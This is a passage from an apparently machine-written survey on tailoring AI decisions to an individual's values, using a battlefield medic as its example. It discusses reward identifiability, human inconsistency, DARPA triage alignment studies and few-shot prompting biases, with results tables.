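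One common assumption about how people err is that they choose partly at random, but pick the better option more often when it is better by a wider margin. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch show that under an assumption of this type, observing the same person in sufficiently different environments can resolve the ambiguity. The frequency of errors then becomes informative. A medic who picks the outsider 55% of the time at a gap of 5 is close to the tipping point, and one who does so 95% of the time is well past it.

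The assumption can be wrong, though. If the medic consistently underestimates strangers' injuries, a model that allows only for random errors will record the mistake as a preference for comrades.

### Prediction needs less than identification

Much of this problem doesn't matter if a model only has to predict which patient this medic would treat. All four explanations of the helicopter crash predict the same choice if it happens again. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that an observer with complete knowledge of someone's behavior can already predict it perfectly. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) treats ambiguity as harmless when every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result in practice. For example, we don't need to know whether *w* is 0.6 or 0.7 to predict that the medic would treat the outsider first at a gap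 of 9.

The lottery experiment supports this reply. Ellis and Huang note that a limited number of choices typically can't determine a person's preferences. Even so, 13 choices raised the model's accuracy from 65% to 74%.

When the remaining explanations lead to different decisions, a developer can still calculate how bad a wrong guess could be. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call the equally plausible reward functions the "feasible set" and recommend the decision with the best worst-case result across that set. For the new roadside bomb, the feasible set is every *w* from 0.56 to 0.77. Treating the own-unit patient would fall short of the medic's preferred choice by at most 1.54 priority points, and treating the outsider by at most 1.67. A cautious system would therefore treat the own-unit patient, but the difference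 is so small that asking the medic would be better.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) emphasizes that how much ambiguity is acceptable depends on the application. Predicting a medic's choices is enough for a system that copies the medic under familiar conditions, but not for one that should leave out the medic's mistakes, because the developer has to know which choices were mistakes.

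It can also fail when conditions change. Suppose the medic gets a scanner that measures every patient's injuries accurately. A medic who had been underestimating strangers' injuries would start treating more outsiders, while one who favors comrades would carry on as before. Their earlier choices could be identical, so a model trained or prompted on those choices could not distinguish the two medics.

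### The ceiling set by human inconsistency

Even a model with exactly the right rule can't match every held-out choice, because people don't always give the same answer to the same question. Suppose that a person choosing between two options takes the favored one with probability *q* each time. Asked twice, they agree with themselves if they take the favored option both times or the other option both times:

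test-retest agreement = *q*² + (1 − *q*)²

The best possible model always predicts the person's favored option, so it is right with probability *q*. If test-retest agreement is 82%, then *q* is 90%, because 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. No model can be expected to exceed 90% accuracy for this person. The ceiling is higher than the agreement figure because either of the person's two answers can differ from the favored option, while the model's prediction never does.

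The ceiling may be lower if some questions are harder than others. A person who always gives the same answer to 64% of the questions and flips a coin on the rest would also agree with themselves 82% of the time, and the best possible accuracy would be 82%. For a mixed set of questions, an agreement of 82% puts the ceiling somewhere between 82% and 90%. A person who remembers last week's answer may also repeat it, which can hide some inconsistency.

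An agreement of 82% is realistic. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) asked 2,058 Americans a set of questions again after at least two weeks, and the average agreement was 81.72%. Some answers were numbers on a scale, so the formula applies only roughly.

Researchers often divide a model's accuracy by the rate at which people agree with their own earlier answers. This turns an accuracy of about 72% on that dataset into 88%, according to *Synthetic Personalities* (2026). A score of 100% means that the model predicts people as well as their own earlier answers do, so a model can score higher. With *q* at 90%, the best possible model would score 0.90/0.82, or about 110%.

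#### How consistent people are

For kidney allocation, Boerstler and colleagues measured *q* directly. They asked members of the public which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Every session repeated the same six pairs, with the order of the patients and their features shuffled. In the larger of their two studies, they analyzed the answers of 52 people. Participants chose their own favored patient at least 99% of the time on the three pairs where almost everyone agreed, and 86% to 88% of the time on the three that divided them. Only five people gave the same answer every time on all six pairs.

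If everyone were equally consistent, those figures for the divisive pairs would correspond to a test-retest agreement of about 76% to 79%. The figures may be slightly too high, because even someone who flipped a coin every time would usually choose one patient more often than the other.

A larger study of the same kind, *Moral Change or Noise?* by Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), followed 404 people over three to five sessions. On average they changed their answers 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the scenario, and did so more often when more of the patients' features conflicted. The researchers also trained small neural networks on each person's choices. The networks' error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people whose answers and apparent decision rules both shifted than for people who were steady in both.

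The problem extends beyond kidneys. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (2022), Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong had 288 people judge six dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save five, twice, about a week apart. Depending on the dilemma, between 8% and 20% of people reversed their judgment. They argue that if people change their judgments without a reason, a single judgment is weak evidence of a person's lasting values.

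These participants were not recruited as clinicians, and the patients and victims were fictional. A medic might be more consistent because of training and protocols, or less consistent because of exhaustion and danger. To find out, a developer would need to ask the actual medic some questions more than once.

#### Hard cases are informative but unreliable

Boerstler and colleagues found that people were least consistent when their other choices implied that they gave the two patients similar priority. These close calls also reveal the most about where a person's tipping point lies.

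Suppose the medic's true *w* is 0.65. At a gap of 5, the own-unit patient leads by only a quarter of a point, so the medic could easily choose the outsider on another day. That one answer would put the model's estimate of *w* above 0.67, which rules out the true value. Asking three times and taking the majority helps a little. If the medic gives the favored answer 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time, but this takes three times as many questions.

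*On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) examined this trade-off in simulations. Choosing the questions expected to reveal the most could speed up learning when people's answers were slightly noisy, but could slow it down when their preferences were very unstable. This method also required a suitable model of how the person decides, so the choice between a weighted sum and a critical-injury rule matters even when selecting the questions.

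Some inconsistency may be a real change of mind. Keswani and colleagues found that some participants relied more and more on their most important feature as the sessions went on. These people might have been getting tired or working out what they really thought. A developer would want to favor the medic's early choices in the first case and the recent ones in the second. A developer can rarely tell which it is from the choices alone, so Keswani and colleagues also call for data on people's reasoning.

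### Telling reasons from patterns

A list of choices doesn't reveal the reasons behind them, so we need to test whether a model follows a person's reasons or only repeats a pattern. We can do this by checking whether the model correctly predicts the person's choices in cases where the two lead to different answers.

To run this test, a researcher writes down a possible reason for the person's choices and a simpler pattern, and checks that both fit every example in the prompt. The researcher then writes new scenarios where the reason and the pattern lead to different choices, asks the person to decide them, and scores the model only on those scenarios. For the medic in the first section, who passed over whoever had caused the accident, a good scenario would be a crash where the person at fault has the lighter injuries. A medic who cares about blame would treat the other, worse-injured patient,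 while a model that had only learned to favor lighter injuries would choose the person at fault.

Testing on ordinary held-out choices can miss this difference. In the 99 settled pairings from the earlier example, the critical-injury rule matches 90% of the choices of a medic who always follows the weighted rule. The weighted rule would also score 90% if the medic followed it only 90% of the time. An accuracy of 90% could therefore mean that the model has the wrong rule for a consistent medic or the right rule for an inconsistent one.

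A few cases where the rules give different answers are enough to distinguish these possibilities. If *q* is 90%, the correct rule should match about nine in ten of the medic's answers, and the rival rule about one in ten. With five such cases, the correct rule would match most of the answers about 99% of the time. It would take more cases if they were close calls.

Passing the test rules out only the patterns the researcher thought to include. A third rule might give the right answers in those cases and fail elsewhere. The test also doesn't show whether the medic's choices reflect a value or a consistent mistake. The model's explanation can't replace the test, because a model can write a plausible reason for either answer.

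The medic's limited time must also be split between answering cases for the prompt and answering cases for the test. A case where two rules lead to different choices would make an excellent example, but once the medic's answer is in the prompt, that case can no longer be used to test the model.

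## Tests with constructed profiles and in the DARPA triage program

Testing a model on a real medic's choices takes the medic's time, and the medic's inconsistency makes the results less clear. Invented target profiles avoid both problems because a formula can generate thousands of correct answers and always gives the same answer to the same question.

Adams and colleagues ran the controlled experiment that comes closest to testing whether showing a model past choices helps, using invented profiles. They compared prompts with and without five examples. In one comparison the examples showed the correct choice for the profile, and in another they showed how to score the options.

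### The two benchmarks

The Moral Integrity Corpus has 35,411 questions, but only 2,325 have at least two replies to choose between. Adams and colleagues tested models on 336 of these and kept another 296 as the bank of possible examples. They also used HelpSteer2, which has two chatbot replies to each question, with 500 questions for testing and another 500 for the bank.

A profile for the moral questions sets target values for some or all of six concerns: care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. A HelpSteer2 profile does the same for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A profile might call for a long, incoherent and unhelpful reply, which hardly any user would want, but such profiles show how far a developer can steer a model.

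The correct reply is the one whose human-assigned scores are closest to the profile. Guessing is right about half the time, and ignoring the profile does no better on average, since a model that always picks the kinder reply is right for profiles high in care and wrong for profiles low in it. An accuracy of 55% is therefore only about five points better than no alignment.

### Showing the correct choices did not help

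In the test of choice examples, every prompt described the profile in words. Half the prompts also included five example scenarios, chosen by BERT similarity to the new scenario. Each example came with the reply that fit the profile and a reason for it. The models were Llama 3B and Mistral 7B, which have about 3 billion and 7 billion parameters.

| Benchmark | Model | Description only | Description and five choices | Scoring, no examples | Scoring, five examples |
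|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral Integrity Corpus | Llama 3B | 50.1% | 49.4% | 53.2% | 55.1% |
| Moral Integrity Corpus | Mistral 7B | 54.1% | 53.7% | 55.8% | 56.2% |
| HelpSteer2 | Llama 3B | 51.1% | 48.5% | 54.4% | 55.2% |
| HelpSteer2 | Mistral 7B | 51.4% | 51.7% | 55.3% | 56.0% |

Adding the correct choices lowered accuracy in three of the four cases and raised it by 0.3 points in the fourth. Adding scoring examples raised accuracy in every case, by 0.4 to 1.9 points.

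The scoring columns are not directly comparable with the choice columns. The scoring figures average over every possible profile, all of which set a value for every attribute. The choice figures average over a sample of 60 profiles for the moral questions and 50 for HelpSteer2, some of which set a value for only one attribute. Each new profile in the choice tests requires rewriting the description in the prompt and running the model again, so testing all 117,649 moral profiles was impractical.

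All of these effects are small. Adams and colleagues call the differences in their main comparison of methods statistically significant because the standard error across all profiles is below 0.1 points. But they tested every profile on the same few hundred scenarios, so an unusual batch of scenarios would shift all the results together. For a single profile, chance variation over 336 two-option scenarios produces a standard error of about 2.7 points. Averaging over profiles reduces this error, but not to 0.1. A gain of 0.4 points could easily disappear with new scenarios, although scoring examples helped in all four cases, which is some evidence of a real effect.

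A much simpler change improved the smaller model's accuracy more. With a description alone, taking the majority of five answers generated with some randomness raised Llama 3B's accuracy on the moral questions to 55.1%, from 50.1% with a single answer generated without randomness.

### Why scoring examples may work better

In the earlier question about forcing a husband to make friends, threatening to break up scores 17 for care and a serious conversation scores 67. If a profile contains only a value for care, the serious conversation is correct whenever that value is above 42, the midpoint between the two scores. From this choice, the model can infer that the target is in the upper part of the scale, but not whether it is 50 or 100. If the profile also covers loyalty or authority, the choice may have had little to do with care.

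The scoring example gives the model both numbers, which are the same for every profile, so the model doesn't have to work out anything about the decision-maker. It only has to learn how the human raters used the scale, for example that a reply can break two rules about care and still score above zero.

Five two-option choices can form only 32 (2⁵) patterns of answers, too few to identify one profile among 117,649. That would take at least 17 choices, and more in practice because many would be redundant. The prompt in this test already described the profile, so the models didn't need to infer it from the choices, and the choices could add little.

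Accuracy also depends on how the system chooses a reply. Training makes language models favor kind, helpful replies, and Adams and colleagues found that models given only a description had particular trouble with the profile that was low on every attribute. This tendency matters less in the scoring method because a formula makes the final choice. When profiles covered all five HelpSteer2 attributes, accuracy with a description alone fell to chance, while the scoring method stayed above it. With choice examples, the model must still weigh all the attributes itself and pick a reply it might otherwise avoid.

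The scoring method is slower, however, because it needs a separate prompt for each attribute. On one graphics card, Llama 3B took about 8 seconds per moral question with a description and 131 seconds with the scoring method. That is a long wait in an emergency, though the scores can be reused for a new profile.

### How far the result generalizes

Every prompt included a description of the profile, so the test measured only what a medic's past choices add to a description. It had no condition with examples alone, so it did not measure whether past choices would help a developer who has a medic's record but no account of the medic's values.

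The models were also weak. Llama 3B scored 50.1% on the moral questions with a description, so it was barely using the profile even when the prompt stated it directly. A model that can't follow a plain instruction to favor care probably can't infer the same preference from five choices. Adams and colleagues tested a 70-billion-parameter Llama only with the description alone and with the full scoring method, so it is unknown whether the larger model would have made better use of choice examples. On HelpSteer2, it raised accuracy from 52.0% to 57.2% with a description and from 59.0% to 68.4% with scoring.

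On the moral questions, however, the larger model made almost no difference. Scoring rose only from 58.1% to 58.9%, and the description-only result fell slightly. Noisy labels may be the reason. Crowd workers wrote their own moral rules for each reply, so a reply's score for authority depends partly on whether they thought of authority. A single worker's rule can move a score by 17 points, as when one rule about talking to a spouse gave the serious conversation 67 for care instead of a neutral 50. A better model can't do much when another worker would have produced a different "correct" answer.

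The example choices came from a formula that weighs every attribute in the profile equally. A real medic might base decisions on one attribute and ignore the rest, which could make the pattern easier to learn from examples, or might choose inconsistently, which would make it harder.

### What a description achieves in triage

Descriptions worked much better in medical triage, where Hu and colleagues tested them without any examples. Cognitive scientists wrote 62 scenarios, most of them testing one attribute, and labeled the options as high or low on it. The researchers told the model to decide as someone high or low on that attribute would. The table gives accuracy for high targets, then low ones. The last column adds the weighted vote described earlier, which subtracts answers given under the opposite instruction.

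| Model | No target | Description | Description and weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 60.6% / 39.4% | 58.3% / 38.6% | 46.5% / 48.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 54.5% / 45.5% | 73.0% / 64.2% | 80.5% / 84.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 54.9% / 45.1% | 68.9% / 54.8% | 75.0% / 75.4% |
| Llama 2 13B | 49.4% / 50.6% | 79.6% / 76.1% | 83.0% / 86.4% |

All four models except Falcon improved substantially. For Llama 2 13B, the vote's benefit came from including answers given under the opposite instruction. Five answers under the target instruction alone did no better than one, at 79.5% and 75.8%.

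These scores are high partly because the task is easy. The researchers designed the labels to be obvious to people, and each target was at one end of the scale. Protocol focus had only three scenarios and fairness only six, so one changed answer can move either score a lot. The results show that a model can act on a clearly stated value when a scenario offers a clear way to do so. A real medic's record would contain harder decisions and less clear-cut preferences.

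One scenario also shows that a model can give the right answer for mixed reasons. An ambulance worker has loaded a wounded robber into an ambulance with room for only one patient, then learns that the clerk the robber shot is inside the store in equally serious condition. Llama 2 13B, told to value continuing care, kept the robber in the ambulance, which was the correct answer. Its explanation cited continuity of care but added that judging a patient's worthiness was inappropriate, a reason closer to fairness, which the instruction had not mentioned. Both values favor the robber in this scenario, so the answer alone doesn't show which one the model followed.

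Ravichandran and colleagues later repeated the test with four newer models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, again without examples. Average accuracy ranged from 65.7% to 75.3% with a description, compared with about 50% without one. The 70-billion-parameter model scored 74.1%, slightly below a 7-billion-parameter model. The best result, 82.6%, came from Kaleido, a model trained specifically to judge whether an action supports or opposes a given value. Kaleido had scored barely above chance on the benchmarks of Adams and colleagues, so a method's ranking on one set of scenarios does not reliably predict its ranking on another.

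### Kitware's scoring system in triage

Kitware applied the scoring method to battlefield scenarios from DARPA's program. In one, a bomber has massive abdominal bleeding and one of the victims has a less serious arm wound. With no target, the model chose to treat the bomber first because the bomber's injury was worse. With a target that put high weight on moral responsibility, the system chose the victim.

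In their triage work, Adams and colleagues report that few-shot examples reduced the error in the model's scores. They also report that the aligned system did better than the baseline on most targets and improved the average alignment score by 31%. The baseline had no target, scoring step or examples, so the 31% measures the effect of the whole system and can't be credited to the examples.

More accurate scores don't always change decisions, either. In the earlier scenario with a soldier from the medic's unit and an enemy fighter, treating the soldier scores 100 for ingroup bias and treating the enemy scores 10. If the model wrongly scores treating the enemy as 0, the midpoint between the scores moves from 55 to 50, and the system chooses differently only if the medic's target lies between those two values. For a medic with a target of 90, correcting the error doesn't change the decision.

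The alignment score is fairly lenient. It is 1 when the average attribute value of the system's choices matches the target, and it falls as that average moves away. Suppose the target is 50 and each of four scenarios has one option that scores 100 and one that scores 0. A medic who takes the 100 option in the first two scenarios and the 0 option in the last two averages 50. A system that makes the opposite choice in all four scenarios also averages 50, so it gets a perfect score.

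Cohn and colleagues use Jensen-Shannon divergence to compare whole distributions of attribute values instead of averages. This measure can distinguish a medic who always chooses moderate options from one who alternates between extremes. But the medic and the system in the example above have identical distributions, so the measure would also not detect their disagreement, although checking each held-out choice separately would reveal it.

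In a 2026 account of the program, Kitware says its system "learned from human operators via few-shot learning". The examples in the method that Adams and colleagues describe are scoring examples, though Kitware's wording could suggest that the prompt contained an operator's decisions. Cohn and colleagues likewise turned people's answers into profiles, which a partner team used to adjust two AI systems.

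### Retrieving stored decisions without a language model

Another group in the program, Molineaux and colleagues, designed a system for military triage in 2024 that does search a bank of past decisions, but without a language model. *Classical AI vs. LLMs for Decision-Maker Alignment in Health Insurance Choices* (Mainali, Sureshbabu and colleagues, 2025) describes how the system works and reports that it improved alignment in simulated triage scenarios.

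The software builds the bank in advance. For each scenario with a known decision, it lists the possible actions and analyzes their likely consequences. The analysis combines Monte Carlo simulation, which simulates many possible futures, with estimates of facts the software can't observe, such as a hidden injury. Rauch and colleagues, who describe the design, chose these analyses to resemble how people think ahead and use rules of thumb under pressure. The software stores each decision with its analysis and the attribute value the decision expresses. It then learns how much weight to give each feature when comparing two cases.

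For each option in a new scenario, the software finds the most similar stored decisions and averages their attribute values to estimate the option's value. It then picks the option whose estimate is closest to the target. Suppose the stored decisions most similar to buying a cheap insurance plan with a high deductible have an average risk tolerance of 0.8, and those most similar to buying an expensive plan average 0.3. For a person with a risk tolerance of 0.5, the software would pick the expensive plan, because 0.3 is closer.

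This is the scoring method again, but with an average of stored cases in place of the language model's judgment. The learned weights are useful because they could let a detail such as who started a fire count for more than the setting, which an ordinary embedding search cannot ensure.

Mainali and colleagues compared a version of this system with GPT-4 and GPT-5 on health insurance choices. They used 5,000 scenarios to build the case bank and 1,000 for testing, each with four plans. They invented three buyers with risk tolerances of 0, 0.5 and 1. GPT-4 and GPT-5 got a written description of the buyer but no examples, and used the weighted vote from Hu and colleagues.

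The case-based system and GPT-4 each chose the correct plan 89.2% of the time, and GPT-5 did so 89.5% of the time, a difference of about nine decisions in 3,000. A written description was therefore as effective as 5,000 stored cases, over a hundred times as many answers as a busy medic could be expected to give.

The totals were equal, but the results differed by buyer. The language models were almost perfect for the two extreme buyers and noticeably worse for the moderate one. GPT-5's overall score and near-perfect results at the extremes imply that it was right only about 70% of the time for the moderate buyer. The case-based system did better for that buyer. Mainali and colleagues suggest that moderate risk tolerance is hard to describe without using words that also fit the extremes.

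If they are right, examples might help most with people whose preferences are hard to put into words. "Moderately cautious" is vague, but accepting one gamble and refusing a slightly worse one shows fairly precisely how much risk a person will accept. The experiment didn't test this, because the language models saw no examples. Mainali and colleagues propose giving the models domain-specific data in future work. The correct answers were also artificial, since a neural network had estimated the risk tolerance each plan expressed.

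Case-based systems need large case banks, but real triage decisions are scarce. *Counterfactual-Based Synthetic Case Generation* (2024) tests three ways of creating artificial cases to address this shortage, using two military triage datasets. A counterfactual is an altered version of a real case that leads to a different decision. Such cases could fill gaps in a bank, but they can't provide new evidence about a particular medic, because someone has to assume what the medic would have decided. If that assumption is wrong, the bank will contain a choice the medic would not have made.

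### The trial with military medics

McVay and colleagues tested whether military medical personnel would hand decisions to an aligned system. They recruited 75 people, most of them combat medics, from the Virginia Air National Guard and the Army's 25th Infantry Division, and report results for 64.

Each participant first answered triage questions that measured the four attributes. The researchers then picked the target profiles that matched the participant most and least closely, and configured an AI system to match each one. Participants reviewed the decisions of the closely matched system, the poorly matched system and a baseline with no target profile. They rated their trust in each decision-maker and, in forced choices, chose which of two they would rather delegate to.

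Trust correlated with alignment at 0.22 when the systems were aligned on a single attribute and at 0.23 when they were aligned on several. Both correlations were statistically significant, but alignment accounted for only about 5% of the variation in trust ratings. In the forced choices, the people delegating chose the aligned system over the baseline 85% of the time. That matches the program's goal for its second phase, which Kitware describes as raising this preference from 60% to 85%.

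Alignment can correlate only weakly with trust ratings even when people strongly prefer the aligned system. Suppose one medic trusts AI and rates the aligned system 5 and the baseline 4, while a skeptical colleague rates them 3 and 2. Both would delegate to the aligned system every time, but most of the variation in their ratings comes from differences between the medics that are unrelated to alignment. The forced choice is therefore more informative for a commander choosing between two available systems, while the correlation is more informative for predicting whether a particular medic will trust a system at all. The weak correlation suggests that other factors affect that trust more than alignment does.

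McVay and colleagues found that the more closely the aligned system matched a participant, the more likely the participant was to prefer it. A general liking for consistency would not explain this, so it is some evidence against the possibility that participants preferred the aligned system only because its decisions followed a clearer pattern than the baseline's.

They also found that answers to the attribute questions predicted how people behaved in a virtual-reality triage exercise, including the order in which they treated patients and whom they evacuated. This partly addresses the concern that people decide differently at a desk than in an emergency, though no lives were at risk in the simulation.

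The trial supports alignment in general, but it doesn't show that people trust a system more when its prompt contains their past choices. McVay and colleagues name Mistral and DeepSeek among the language models they tested, but they don't identify the decision algorithm that participants saw or say whether it used selected examples. The documentation for Kitware's code lists in-context examples in an aligned system for the first-phase evaluation, but the medics may have judged a different system. Even if they judged Kitware's scoring method, each participant's own answers would only have been used to choose the target profile.

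A preference for an aligned system is also not necessarily wise. A medic who underestimates strangers' injuries might well prefer a system that makes the same mistake. This matters because Turek (2024), in *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program*, describes the alignment score as a way to establish "appropriate trust".

A direct test of the method would compare two versions of the same model, one prompted with the participant's own past choices and the other with another medic's, with no description of either person's values. If participants preferred to delegate to the version with their own choices, the choices in the prompt would have to be the reason.

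## What models copy from examples

When a model predicts a medic's held-out choices better with five of the medic's past choices in its prompt, it may have picked up what the medic cares about or only simpler patterns in the examples. If the medic chose option B in four of the five, the model might just answer B more often. It might favor the answer in the last example, or it might only have learned to reply with a single letter, which makes its answers easier to score.

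### Early findings

In 2021, soon after few-shot prompting became common, Zhao and colleagues identified two biases in how models use examples. *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (2025) defines majority-label bias as favoring the answer that appears most often in the examples, and recency bias as favoring answers that appear near the end. In 2022, Lu and colleagues showed that reordering the same examples could move accuracy from near-random to near-optimal, according to *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026).

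That same year, Min and colleagues found that replacing the answers in the examples with random ones had little effect on performance in various classification and multiple-choice tasks, according to *How Far Can In-Context Alignment Go?* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024). If the same were true of a medic's past choices, a developer could replace them with random ones and get about the same predictions.

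Labels probably matter more when the examples are one person's past choices. A model can already classify movie reviews as positive or negative, so wrong labels in the prompt do limited harm, but its only information about this medic comes from the prompt. A study of hotel bookings, described below, supports this, since changing which rooms a traveler had chosen pushed the models' later choices in opposite directions.

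Examples can help a great deal without conveying anything personal. Huang and colleagues tested Llama 2 models that had not been trained to act as assistants. They varied whether the prompt included formatting marks, a general instruction and three sample questions with answers, and had GPT-4o grade the replies out of five. The 7-billion-parameter model scored at least 4.19 with the samples, while the 70-billion-parameter model scored at most 3.81 without them. The samples were the same for every question and mostly showed what a good reply looks like. A developer who compares a prompt containing a medic's choices with one containing no examples could mistake this benefit for alignment with the medic.

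### Frequent answers and favored positions

Majority-label bias persists in at least some newer models. Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, had Llama 3.1 8B judge whether answers to questions about videos were correct. The prompt contained four judged examples, and the researchers varied how many were labeled "yes". On one dataset, human judges accepted 56.5% of 200 answers. With one or two "yes" examples, the model accepted between 55% and 58%. With three, it accepted 86%, wrongly accepting 66 answers and wrongly rejecting 7.

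Three "no" examples had no matching effect. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the model already tended to answer "yes", so the "yes" examples added to that tendency while the "no" examples only offset it. In triage, if a model tends to treat the worst injuries first, a few past choices of that kind might make it do so almost always, while the same number of opposite choices might barely change its answers. The evidence is limited because only one set of examples had three "yes" answers, and it also had a different mix of questions. Tests with a single example gave similar results, with a "yes" example raising acceptance by 5 to 7 points.

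The effect seems smaller in larger models. In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, on yes-or-no judgments about code, online comments and meals. The models made each judgment either in a fresh conversation or after a run of earlier verdicts that were 90% "yes" or 90% "no". The earlier verdicts shifted the next one by about five percentage points on average, and five earlier verdicts had as much effect as fifty. Temkit distinguishes this from majority-label bias because the earlier verdicts were turns in a conversation, not labeled examples. The effect was about twice as strong on items where the model had been uncertain, and models are probably uncertain about many triage dilemmas.

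A model may also favor an answer because of its position. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, gave models a multiple-choice exam four times, once with every correct answer at A, once at B, once at C and once at D. The table shows the gap in percentage points between each model's scores at its best and worst positions.

| Model | No examples | Five examples | Five examples with written reasoning |
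|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 | 5.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 8.1 |

Examples made the bias much worse in the smallest model and noticeably worse in DeepSeek-V3.2, possibly because some letters were the correct answer more often than others in the examples. Written reasoning reduced the gap for most models, but not for GPT-5.2. Li and colleagues found that models built to reason at length before answering showed almost no bias.

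These results may understate how much position matters in triage. An exam question has a right answer, which a capable model can recognize wherever it appears. When neither option is clearly better, position can influence the choice more. Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, asked models to choose between two hotel rooms. Llama 3.2 3B always chose the room listed first. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which are far more capable, also tended to choose the room listed first, even after the researchers swapped the two.

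### Stating a priority or showing it

If examples convey so much besides a person's values, a developer might do better to state the values directly. *Right vs. Right* (Yuan, Murukannaiah and Singh, 2024) compared the two approaches with 20 models and 1,730 dilemmas. Each dilemma sets two values against each other, such as truth and loyalty or justice and mercy. In one, a woman learns that her brother is cheating on his wife, and she can either urge him to confess or keep his secret.

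The researchers first recorded which action each model recommended without guidance. They then asked for the opposite priority. Some prompts stated it, for example by telling the model that loyalty is more important than truth. Others gave one, five or ten examples, from different areas of life, of people always acting on the preferred value. The table shows how often three of the stronger models changed their original choice.

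| Model | Stated priority | One example | Best result with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 83.1% | 13.6% | 44.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 77.8% | 11.7% | 42.7% |
| GPT-4o | 71.0% | 19.5% | 40.0% |

The stated priority worked far better. Going from one example to five helped most models, but going from five to ten made little difference to GPT-4o (39.3% to 40.0%) and lowered Qwen2 72B's result from 28.3% to 18.7%.

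Each example contains only a scenario and the action taken, with no letter and no alternative. This rules out the simplest way models could have copied a position instead of a value, a possibility raised by Yuan and colleagues' description of their examples as always choosing "the first action". The researchers also tested both directions, with examples that always favored the first value and examples that always favored the second.

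In the published prompt, however, the final question lists the action for the first value as option A. A model that tends to choose A would therefore appear to favor the first value. This probably had little effect on the best models, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet recommended the same action 96.1% of the time when the researchers swapped the options. It could have affected weaker models more.

Leaving out the rejected action is a bigger problem, because the model has to infer which value the person passed over. The stated priority names both values in the same terms the researchers used to generate the dilemmas. The comparison therefore favored the stated priority, and examples that showed both options might have done better. The comparison still suggests that a developer who already knows a medic's priority should write it down.

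The models also had strong preferences of their own. In dilemmas where rephrasing the question didn't change a model's answer, models chose truth over loyalty 93% of the time. Examples from someone who puts loyalty first have to overcome that tendency. The choices of a medic with unusual values may therefore be the hardest to reproduce from examples, even though that medic has the most to gain from an aligned model.

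### Cheap and expensive past choices

The hotel study shows what happens when past choices all point the same way. Reusens and colleagues gave three large models 240 pairs of rooms that differed in price, view, floor and several extras, and asked them to choose for a user. From the choices, they estimated how much each feature was worth:

willingness to pay = effect of the feature on the choice / effect of one extra dollar on the choice

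If a harbor view makes a room as much more attractive as a HK$500 discount would, the view is worth HK$500.

With no information about the user, the models valued access to the hotel's club at HK$849 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) to HK$1,874 (Llama 3.3 70B) a night. Human guests in an earlier study valued it at HK$437. The researchers then added one or three of the user's past choices to the prompt. A single choice came either from a random pair of rooms or from a pair built to differ as much as possible. In the sets of three, the user always took the cheaper room, always took the more expensive room, or took a mix of the two.

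The examples had the clearest effects when all three choices were cheap or all three were expensive. Three cheap choices generally lowered the models' valuations, while three expensive ones raised the value of club access 6.4 times for Llama, 8.5 times for GPT-4o and about 10 times for Gemini. Every model then valued the club at over HK$7,000 a night, although no room in the study cost more than HK$3,200. These are evidently not sensible prices for the club. Price had probably almost stopped affecting the models' choices, and because a feature's value is its effect divided by the effect of price, this inflates the value of every feature.

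It's hard to say whether this was a mistake. Three expensive bookings, like the medic's choices in the theory section, have several possible explanations. The researchers generated the rooms at random, so the expensive room wasn't always the nicer one, and a model could reasonably infer that this traveler doesn't care about money.

One result does look like copying. The researchers also described the user as a business traveler whose company was paying and who wanted the stay to be as comfortable as possible. With only that description, Gemini still slightly preferred lower prices, all else being equal. When the prompt also included three expensive choices, it preferred higher prices. Someone who wants comfort has no reason to pay more for an identical room, so Gemini seems to have copied the choice of expensive rooms without the likely reason for it, which was comfort.

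The effect of a single example was less predictable. When the example showed the user choosing the cheaper of two very different rooms, Llama's and Gemini's valuations of every feature fell, but GPT-4o's rose for every feature except the minibar.

The wording of the descriptions also affected how much the models valued each option. Cutting a clause about breakfast and evening cocktails from the club's description roughly halved the club's value. A longer and more flattering description of the harbor view nearly doubled the view's value for Gemini and more than quadrupled it for the other two models. In a triage prompt, a patient described in three sentences might gain an advantage over a patient described in one, whatever the medic's past choices were.

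### Learning from one choice after another

A model that infers a person's values should predict better as it sees more of their choices. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tested this with simulated travelers. There were 624 possible travelers, each with fixed preferences about departure time, duration, number of stops and price. In each of five rounds, the model recommended one of three flights and then learned which one the traveler wanted. After each round, the researchers checked the model's predictions on 100 new sets of flights.

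They compared the models with an ideal assistant that follows Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in light of evidence:

P(preferences | choice) ∝ P(choice | preferences) · P(preferences)

The assistant starts by treating all 624 travelers as equally likely. Because the simulated travelers never make mistakes, each choice rules out everyone who would have chosen differently. For example, if the traveler picks a $750 nonstop flight over a $100 flight with two stops, the assistant rules out anyone who cares only about low prices. It then recommends the best flight given the travelers who remain, a task where guessing would be right a third of the time.

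| Predictor | After one choice | After five choices |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 37% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| Llama 3 70B | 45% | 58% |
| Human participants | 39% | 47% |
| Ideal assistant | 58% | 81% |

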